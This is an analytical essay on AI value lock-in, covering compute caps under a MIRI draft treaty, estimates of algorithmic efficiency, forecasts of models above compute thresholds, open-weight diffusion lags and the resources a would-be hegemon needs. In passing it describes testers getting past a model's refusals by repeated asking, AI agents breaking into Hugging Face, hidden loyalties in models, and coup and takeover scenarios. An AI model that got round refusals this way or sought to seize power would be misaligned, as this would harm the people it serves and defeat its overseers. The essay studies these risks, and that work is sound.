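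If the ban failed, the number of capable actors could rise very suddenly. A training run at the cap is fairly cheap, since 16 H100s could complete it in two years, so a great many organisations could afford one. Suppose lock-in requires a fixed level of AI capability somewhat above what a run at the cap can produce. Nobody who obeys the cap can then train a model that reaches it. When better algorithms bring that level within the cap, all of these organisations become able to reach it at about the same time. Without a cap, the biggest spenders would have reached it years earlier. A cap could therefore lengthen the period with no capable actors, but cause many to become capable at once instead of a few at first.

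### Bostrom's four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Control of inputs is one part of a wider set of remedies. In his paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a dangerous technology from leading to catastrophe:

1. restrict technological development;
2. ensure that there is no large population of actors with the full human range of motives;
3. establish extremely effective preventive policing;
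4. establish effective global governance.

The first could keep the number of capable actors down by preventing the necessary means from appearing. The second would reduce the number of defectors but not the number of capable actors. Policing and global governance would mostly work by stopping individuals and states that already had the means.

Bostrom also gives examples of narrower measures that would protect against some dangers. Governments could, for instance, limit DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. Biologists could still order what they needed from these providers.

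The MIRI proposal combines restrictions on technology with global governance. It needs relatively little policing as long as dangerous AI requires large data centres, because inspectors can watch a few thousand buildings without watching everyone. But with each improvement in efficiency, they have to monitor smaller machines, until controlling the input amounts to the universal surveillance it was supposed to make unnecessary.

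### Whoever controls the input

An institution that can withhold an essential input from everyone else is in a good position to use that input itself. If chip controls left only the actors who ran them able to lock in values, the success of the controls would depend on how those actors behaved.

Under the MIRI draft, an executive council would oversee the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add others later. Every new decision would need the consent of all members, and any member could veto decisions by the technical body that did the daily work. The two governments could therefore lift the cap only together, and other countries would have no vote. Inspectors from either government could also block any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, wherever it took place.

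The vetoes would protect against a hasty end to the agreement but make it harder to keep the cap effective. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A single member could therefore let the cap lose its effect by refusing to lower it.

Scher and colleagues accept that centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present course is much worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and little would stop them from keeping that power permanently. The agreement would forbid everyone, including the governments in charge, to build such a system. That makes it stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty,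 which allowed five states to keep their bombs for the time being.

This reply holds only as long as the two governments obey their own rules, because the chips would still exist. A government that expelled the inspectors could use its data centres immediately, and the researchers concede that it might then build superintelligence before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the delay to perhaps a decade or more, but would mean losing the benefits of existing AI. The researchers chose to keep the chips and rely on verification and the threat of intervention. At least two states would then be close to being capable, even if none actually was.

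### Whether control comes before the deliberation it protects

Stocker objects that a long reflection would itself require irreversible choices, and he uses nuclear war as an example. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people would have to create either one before deliberating about whether they wanted it.

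Stocker also thinks that waiting would be unstable. If the first group to explore the galaxy would gain more by going than by waiting, a selfish group will go. The more likely someone is to go, the less anyone else gains by holding back, so if everyone knows this, the chance of completing the reflection falls to zero. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

The nuclear record suggests a partial answer. For eighty years, a mixture of scarce material, alliances and treaties has kept the number of nuclear states low without a world government. It has not eliminated the risk of nuclear war, as Stocker's standard requires, and it has lasted less than a hundredth of the 10,000 years MacAskill suggested. Still, his argument about selfish groups is too strong because it assumes that nothing changes the payoffs. Control of an input could make an early departure impossible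 or too expensive to be worth trying.

An agreement on chips could also be less permanent than a world government. Scher and colleagues intend theirs to last for decades if necessary, and suggest conditions for ending it, such as years of demonstrated success in aligning AI and safeguards against misuse and concentrated power. Adopting such an agreement would be a large political choice, but later generations could reverse it. The controls would be more likely to become entrenched if people extended them from decades to millennia, because almost everyone alive would have grown up under them and the controllers would have had much longer to find reasons to stay in charge.

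Stocker thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that reflection could take much less time. A computer the size of a planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, while all human thought so far may amount to only about 10^36 operations. If such a machine could work out what is valuable within days, nobody would have to hold back for thousands of years. He answers that people would still have to build it first, and might make irreversible mistakes on the way. The MIRI agreement would also forbid such AI until its safety conditions were met, so people would have to deliberate more slowly in the meantime.

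## How fast the cost of building a given AI capability falls

The cap on training computation in the MIRI draft would lose its effect at the rate that algorithms improve, and some estimates put that rate much higher than threefold or sixfold a year. The rate matters just as much without a treaty, because it determines how soon actors with small budgets can afford capabilities that only the richest can afford now.

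### Two costs that move in opposite directions

GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, according to Pilz and colleagues, Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Meanwhile, reaching new levels of capability became much more expensive. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) finds that spending on hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. The computation used has grown faster, about 4.6-fold a year, because chips have also improved and runs have become longer.

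Public figures for the cost of frontier models are scarce and mostly old. The European Commission, relying on Epoch's work from 2024, estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* infers from this that training took between about 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Malik's *70 Years of AI*, a personal project that uses Epoch's data, gives $388 million as the highest training cost on record up to 2025.

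A computing cluster costs far more than a single training run on it. In May 2025 Epoch wrote that developers were already building clusters worth around $10 billion, and its median projection for the largest cluster in 2030 is $200 billion. Actors who rent a cluster for a few months don't need that much money, but they need an owner willing to rent to them.

The largest training run in Epoch's list, which goes up to mid-2025, is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models in the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several others, it estimated the computation from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known computation. The leading closed developers do not appear to have published the training cost or computation of their 2026 models, so outsiders can only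 guess what the present frontier costs.

### Measuring the fall

Cheaper chips account for a small part of the fall in cost. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Epoch's more recent figures for the largest training runs are consistent with this. Computation grew 4.6-fold a year and spending grew threefold, which leaves about 1.5-fold for better chips and longer runs together.

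Algorithms have contributed more than chips. In image classification, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the gain from chips gives about 3.6-fold a year. The cost of training an image classifier fell at almost the same rate between 2017 and 2021, dropping 200-fold, or about 3.8-fold a year.

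It is harder to measure progress in language models, because tests go out of date. A test that distinguishes well between the models of 2020 is trivial for those of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores at once puts models that never took the same test on a single scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

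The next step relates capability to training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much capability additional computation adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in computation. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

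That estimate of *k* comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give annual gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but the third gives twentyfold, and the researchers can't explain why. After also allowing for statistical error, they estimate that the annual gain could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold.

Their figures also show how large the performance effect is. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, whereas better algorithms and data alone would have added about 0.3. A developer that kept its training computation constant would have needed nearly two years to match one year of frontier progress. It would still have reached capability levels that the frontier had already passed, but its gap to the frontier would have grown.

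Scher (2025), who also worked on the MIRI draft agreement, uses a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and finds the first model that reached it. He then finds every later model that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model that had done so. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the required computation is falling. He repeats this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each line was about 60-fold.

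The individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok-3, which used a huge amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less, and Scher acknowledges that nobody had made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. When he left out Grok-3 and another very large model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

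As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, which implies that the computation needed for a given capability fell at a rate of at least fortyfold a year. Overall, he guesses that it falls twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

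Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites two that put the annual gain at about threefold, both with very wide ranges. One covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of between three- and fourfold, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Another is based on the price of running models, so the three may agree partly by coincidence. The best guess in Epoch's newsletter is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though the newsletter warns that this guess could easily change from day to day.

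### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which reduces the computation needed to match an existing model, from frontier progress, in which better algorithms let developers build models with new capabilities. Catch-up can be faster because a developer can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model.

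Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate because they want to know how computation in the final training run relates to capability. Scher includes them because developers do use existing models to train new ones. His choice is better for estimating how soon others could match a given capability. However, he assumes that others can use the leader's outputs, which the leader could restrict. A leader that kept its best model secret would slow others' efforts to catch up without affecting its own progress.

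The estimate also depends on the test chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that if the required score is easy, early models could have reached it with a little more computation, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. If the score is hard, early models might have needed an enormous amount of computation, so almost all the improvement looks algorithmic. Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known tests. Scher acknowledges this limitation, which makes later models look more efficient than they are for practical work.

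Better data may explain a large part of the gains. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch's newsletter argues that algorithms alone are unlikely to explain a gain that large, because the two designs aren't that different. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate much of it with other models. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in a year. Where expensive data has replaced computation, the total cost of reaching a capability has fallen more slowly than these estimates suggest.

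Some innovations also help large training runs more than small ones. In an experiment described in the newsletter, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of over 20,000, although that is about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. If the pattern holds, an actor with a small budget benefits less from a new method than the estimates imply. Progress would also slow if the largest training runs stopped growing.

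Most of the estimates leave out the computation developers use after pre-training, for example to train a model to reason step by step. Scher thinks this was less than a tenth of the pre-training computation for most of the models he used. But reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer a question, which shifts part of the cost from the developer to the user.

The evidence suggests that the cost of matching an existing model falls at a rate well above threefold. The sixtyfold estimate depends on a few very steep lines and on how Scher weighted them. A rate of roughly ten- or twentyfold fits most of the evidence, though it would not be surprising if the true rate were several times higher or lower.

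If the computation needed for a given capability falls twentyfold a year, the MIRI cap would have to fall by a factor of 3.2 million in five years, to about 3 × 10^17 operations. A reader of Scher's post argues that fast catch-up would be less worrying if it came mainly from distillation, because a copy made with little computation would then need an original trained with much more. Nobody could legally train that original under the agreement, so the cap might itself slow the decline.

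### Forecasts of how many models will pass fixed thresholds

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing a systemic risk if their training took more than 10^25 operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed this threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. They project the total computation that will be used to train AI, divide it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions developers have used in the past, and count how many exceed each threshold.

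Epoch's 2025 report makes a similar forecast for notable models, which include highly cited and record-setting ones. It projects about 30 trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 number could be about 60 if investment levels off, or more than 500 in a boom.

The forecast numbers are much lower when the threshold moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect only about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Epoch's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, and its low scenario has three. Neither forecast is about lock-in, but they illustrate why the kind of threshold matters. The number of models that met the threshold would soon reach the hundreds if lock-in required a fixed amount of training computation, but would hardly grow if it required being near the frontier.

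The counts so far suggest that the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range, 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, is too low. Epoch had found 33 such models by mid-2025, the oldest being GPT-4 from March 2023, and could not rule out another 22. Reaching 103 from 33 by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 38% a year, and reaching 306 would take about 89%. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. If they did, the total may already be close to 103.

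In October 2026 the European Commission was reviewing replies about safety measures from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission has not named the companies, and some may have no model above the threshold. Still, it had earlier written that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk.

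The upper end of the forecast is less certain, because Kumar and Manning assume that training computation grows 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in an October 2026 *Data Insights* item that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over four years, computation would grow about 280-fold at the first rate and about 39-fold at the second. Developers can use a larger share of their chips for training for a while, but not indefinitely. Slower growth would matter most for the higher thresholds, since many companies can already afford a run of 10^25 operations.

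### Models, developers and capable actors

The 33 models in Epoch's list come from only 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so three companies account for more than half. Repeat releases by the same developer raise the number of models without adding to the number of developers able to build one. The number of models also depends on definitions. In its forecast, Epoch counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator might count them separately.

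The number of developers also differs from the number of capable actors. The 12 developers are based in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, so if a government can take control of the companies on its territory, there may be only four independent powers among them. But several executives at a single company might each be able to misuse the same model, as in the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe. The list leaves out anyone who could afford to build such a model but has chosen not to.

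None of the twelve could lock in its values for the world with a model of this size. Regulators chose the 10^25 threshold, and nobody knows how much computation a model would need to make lock-in possible, or whether any amount would be enough. Forecasts of model counts are useful mainly for showing how quickly the count can grow once a threshold is within reach.

### How long until many actors could pay

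Suppose that a capability first costs $1 billion. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches $1 million after log 1,000 / log *r* years. The estimates of algorithmic efficiency give very different answers:

| Annual fall in computation needed | Years if chip prices stay the same | Years if chips also improve 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 3.2 |
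| 10-fold | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Cheaper chips shorten the time by a year and a half at the slowest rate and by almost nothing at the fastest. If the capability first cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, reaching $1 million would take only 2.1 years longer with costs falling threefold a year, 1.3 years longer at sixfold and 0.6 at sixtyfold, leaving out improvements in chips.

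These times depend on the rate persisting for the whole period, but Scher's data cover only about two and a half years. Researchers might run out of ways to make models more efficient, or AI that does research might find them faster. The capability may also require some minimum amount of computation, whatever the method. The calculation also assumes that cost falls in proportion to computation, but data and skilled staff might not get cheaper at the same rate.

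The number of actors who can build a capability depends on how many can spend what it costs. A simple assumption is that the number of actors able to spend a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount. If ten actors can spend $1 billion, then a thousand can spend $10 million. A hundredfold fall in cost would therefore raise the number of actors from ten to a thousand. This would take 4.2 years if the cost fell threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.1 years at sixtyfold.

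Counts of existing models provide a rough test of this assumption. When Epoch made its forecast in 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train, compared with the 33 it found above 10^25. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold therefore included about ten times as many models. If the number of actors followed the same pattern, a hundredfold fall in cost would turn ten actors into a hundred. The comparison is crude because Epoch probably missed many of the smaller models, and large developers made some of those it found.

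Those models show who has trained one, but many more actors could have afforded to. The simple assumption gives 10,000 actors at $1 million, but far more firms and wealthy people could find that much money. The assumption therefore probably underestimates how many actors could pay small sums.

It also treats money as the only barrier. A buyer with $10 million may be unable to get enough chips, hire people who know how to use them, or learn methods that the leaders keep secret. If the capability needed for lock-in depends on what rivals have, the thousand actors would also have to compete with leaders who spend a hundred times as much on far better models.

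## How open weights and copying spread capabilities

If everyone had to train their own models, an actor with a $1 million budget would have to wait roughly two to six years to afford a capability that first cost $1 billion. Copying can shorten that wait to months, because someone who downloads a finished model pays nothing for the research and training behind it.

### Getting a model without training one from scratch

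When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and share the model, paying only for the computation. Developers of closed models watch for misuse, filter answers and ban users, but publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but others can often train the refusals away. When V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused some hacking tasks, the institute's testers got past the refusals without retraining the model, by asking a few more times.

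Many governments build on open models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 start from an existing open model, 17 from scratch, and 4 do both. A government that builds on someone else's model may get a capability it could never have afforded to develop itself. But if the original developer gave the model a hidden loyalty, of the kind Davidson and his co-authors fear, the government's version might have it too.

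Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, mainly helps other AI developers, because it takes expertise, a training budget and access to the stronger model. The stronger model's developer can cut off access but can't remove what the copy has already learned. The copy may also lack some of the stronger model's abilities. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. If the leading models block answers about hacking, a model trained on their outputs has few examples to learn from.

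Theft could give someone a leading developer's best model even before its release. The thief has to break into a well-defended company or recruit an insider, and then needs the hardware to run the model. The American security think tank CNAS (2024) wrote that closed developers were investing vast resources to prevent theft. A developer can't recover stolen weights and may not know that they have been copied. However, a thief has good reason to keep the model private, so a theft might add one capable actor, while publication would add many.

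Paid access reaches the most people, because a user needs no special hardware. At advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 for V4-Pro. Paid access is a poor basis for lock-in because the supplier can watch what customers do and cut them off at any time, and MacAskill's procedure is impossible without the weights. A customer might still get useful help with planning or persuasion while seeking power, if the supplier didn't notice in time.

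### How far behind open models are

The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes available to a given class of other actors. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 for people who rely on published weights. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

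This standard is generous because a model can meet it even if the best estimate of its score is lower. If the best estimate had to be higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

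AISI measured the lag for hacking. Its researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks testing particular skills, such as finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 from five months earlier. The researchers also had models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The researchers treat this result as weaker evidence because they had fewer simulated networks than tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

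AISI warns against using these results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. They also don't show whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen.

More recent figures are less favourable to open models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 matched the hacking performance in October 2026 that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, open models were about seven months behind closed ones in a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

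An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. This is why AISI could find GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind while its American counterpart, CAISI, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

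### Benchmarks and real use

Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis from May 2026, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions are supposed to stay secret. It measures how long open models took to match the scores of closed models on 17 tests. For instance, DeepSeek's open model R1 passed several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's closed model o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. By May 2026 the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

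The researchers suspect that the lag is longer in practical work. Large closed developers probably have more varied data and more feedback from businesses, and depend less on impressive test scores. Epoch's index also leaves out models that only their developers can test. Developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

Other problems exaggerate the lag. To keep private questions secret, researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can make the models perform worse. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, though a determined attacker might. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in a supposedly private mathematics test, which could have raised its models' scores. The estimates also differ on the trend. The LessWrong researchers found that the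 lag had grown since January 2025, whereas AISI found that it had shrunk.

For demanding practical work, six to ten months seems a better guess than four for how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, though nobody has measured it directly. The lag also depends on what hardware an actor has. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year of their release, but running many copies of a large model takes far more hardware.

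### Whether developers will keep publishing their best models

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. OpenAI and Google release some open models too, such as gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4, but keep their best ones closed. Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which use it for defence.

Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Chinese developers had become more cautious that year. Alibaba unveiled the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing its weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to attack computer systems. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after a security review and after warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

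In December DeepSeek announced that it might withhold the weights of future models if it could not demonstrate a margin of safety against severe risks. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control over AI. Approval to offer a model online does not cover publishing its weights. DeepSeek plans to test models it may publish with its online safeguards switched off, because those safeguards would not protect a downloaded copy. It has not withheld the weights of any particular model or abandoned open release.

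China's government wants both openness and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called in July for open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of models that the government considers "world-leading".

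By August 2026, the American government had done less about open models. A new voluntary White House framework provided for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter published by Nvidia and Microsoft (2026), argued that the United States should build a strong open ecosystem rather than rely on a single frontier model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

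The UK was testing open models after their release, while the European Commission was making safety inquiries under the AI Act. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiered release to replace the choice between fully open and fully closed. Their Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, also doubts that open models make Europe independent. Its *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

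A capability can spread even if most developers are cautious, because it reaches everyone once any one developer publishes a model that has it. This makes release a case of Bostrom's unilateralist's curse. If five developers decided independently and each had an 80% chance of holding back, all five would hold back only about a third of the time. A Chinese export ban would change this, since one government could stop most of the leading publishers of open weights at once.

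Restricting models' abilities in hacking and biology would probably do little to limit the capabilities most useful for lock-in. A developer can leave material on cyberattacks out of a model's training, but customers pay for skill in planning, research and managing large organisations, and a would-be hegemon needs the same skills. This is an inference from the policies, none of which is about lock-in.

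### The dispute over release

The strongest evidence against open release comes from hacking. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

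Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in The Next Web, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

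Some also argue that openness keeps power from becoming too concentrated. The industry letter that Nvidia published makes the commercial argument that competition lowers prices and keeps customers from becoming dependent on a single supplier. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models can prevent a top-down system in which a government interferes with access to information.

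Open models can make coups and value lock-in harder by narrowing the lead of whoever has the best AI. Davidson and his co-authors identify exclusive access to the best AI as a risk factor for coups, and a good open model helps a leader's opponents resist. Suppose that locking in values requires AI a year ahead of anyone else's. Nobody could do it if open models were only four months behind, but the leader could if developers stopped publishing their models and its nearest rival was eighteen months behind.

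If lock-in instead takes a fixed level of capability, each release of a model at that level adds actors able to lock in values, possibly thousands. Nobody knows which kind of threshold applies, so releasing a model is much easier to justify when it is clearly too weak to meet a fixed one.

### Using the lag to prepare

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts that AI could soon help terrorists cause mass deaths, but rejects trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Building the best model at any time takes a huge computing cluster, which governments can track. But controls on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, run into the same problem as the MIRI cap. She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium,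 until the traces in soil are enough and governments have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls were extremely costly even though they could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

Toner proposes that society treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can see from frontier models what bad actors will soon be able to do, and they have until the capability spreads to prepare. They could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build new AI models into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, partly because limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers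 build it.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release by a year or two, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparations start before the first model has them. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, because several dangers could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, since nobody could withdraw the models.

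She limits her argument to misuse by bad actors who get a capability late, and excludes AI that takes power for itself. The buffer could help the world prepare for later actors able to lock in values, but it doesn't protect against the first, which alone has the capability while the lag lasts.

### What four months would allow

A software company with access to a frontier model could use four months to find and fix many of its security flaws, although its customers would have to install the fixes. A company that sells synthetic DNA could start screening its orders. Vaccines would take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published, despite an enormous emergency effort. Legal protection against lock-in, such as rules on who may command an automated army, would probably take years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from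 proposal to entry into force.

A four-month lead is easily enough for a coup, which can succeed or fail within days. It might even be enough to claim much of the galaxy. If star systems are easy to hold and all spacecraft travel at the same speed, a group that launches four months early arrives everywhere four months early. But its rivals might build faster craft in the meantime, and the leader would have to build its launchers before its rivals caught up.

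At the present pace of progress, a four-month lead seems too short for conquering the other great powers, because armies and factories take longer than that to build. Kokotajlo estimates that such a short lead might be decisive, but he assumes that progress is about a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. If AI progress became ten times as fast and open models still lagged by four months, they would be behind by 40 months of progress at today's pace. Followers could use AI to speed up their own research, which might shorten the lag. But they would still have to train and test each model before publishing it, and safety reviews like the one DeepSeek has announced would add to the delay.

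## What an actor needs besides a capable model

To lock in values, someone who has downloaded the weights of an excellent model would still have to run it on enough chips, find people or other AI systems to direct the work, and gain control of weapons, factories or territory. Nobody seems to have measured how much of each lock-in would require, so any conclusion about which actors could achieve it is an inference from studies of data centres, prices, programming and laboratory work.

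### Why the number of copies matters

The weights determine how well each copy of a model performs, and the chips determine how many copies can work at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs the memory of thirteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, although those chips can handle many requests at once. A small group could afford sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, and run a large open model on them. But a company with 200,000 H100s could run 12,500 times as many copies of the same model.

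On some problems, running more copies of a model can make up for lower quality. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and someone can recognise the right answer, then 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one solution. Extra copies are useless if the model can't solve the problem at all, and if nobody can recognise the right answer, they mostly add more wrong answers to choose from. Searching for security flaws suits large numbers of copies, because an attacker can test whether a flaw works. Planning the takeover of a country suits them less well, because the plotters may get only one chance to test a plan for real.

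The number of copies of a model an actor can run matters more for keeping power than for gaining it. An institution that watched everyone might need at least one copy for each person.

### Who has the chips

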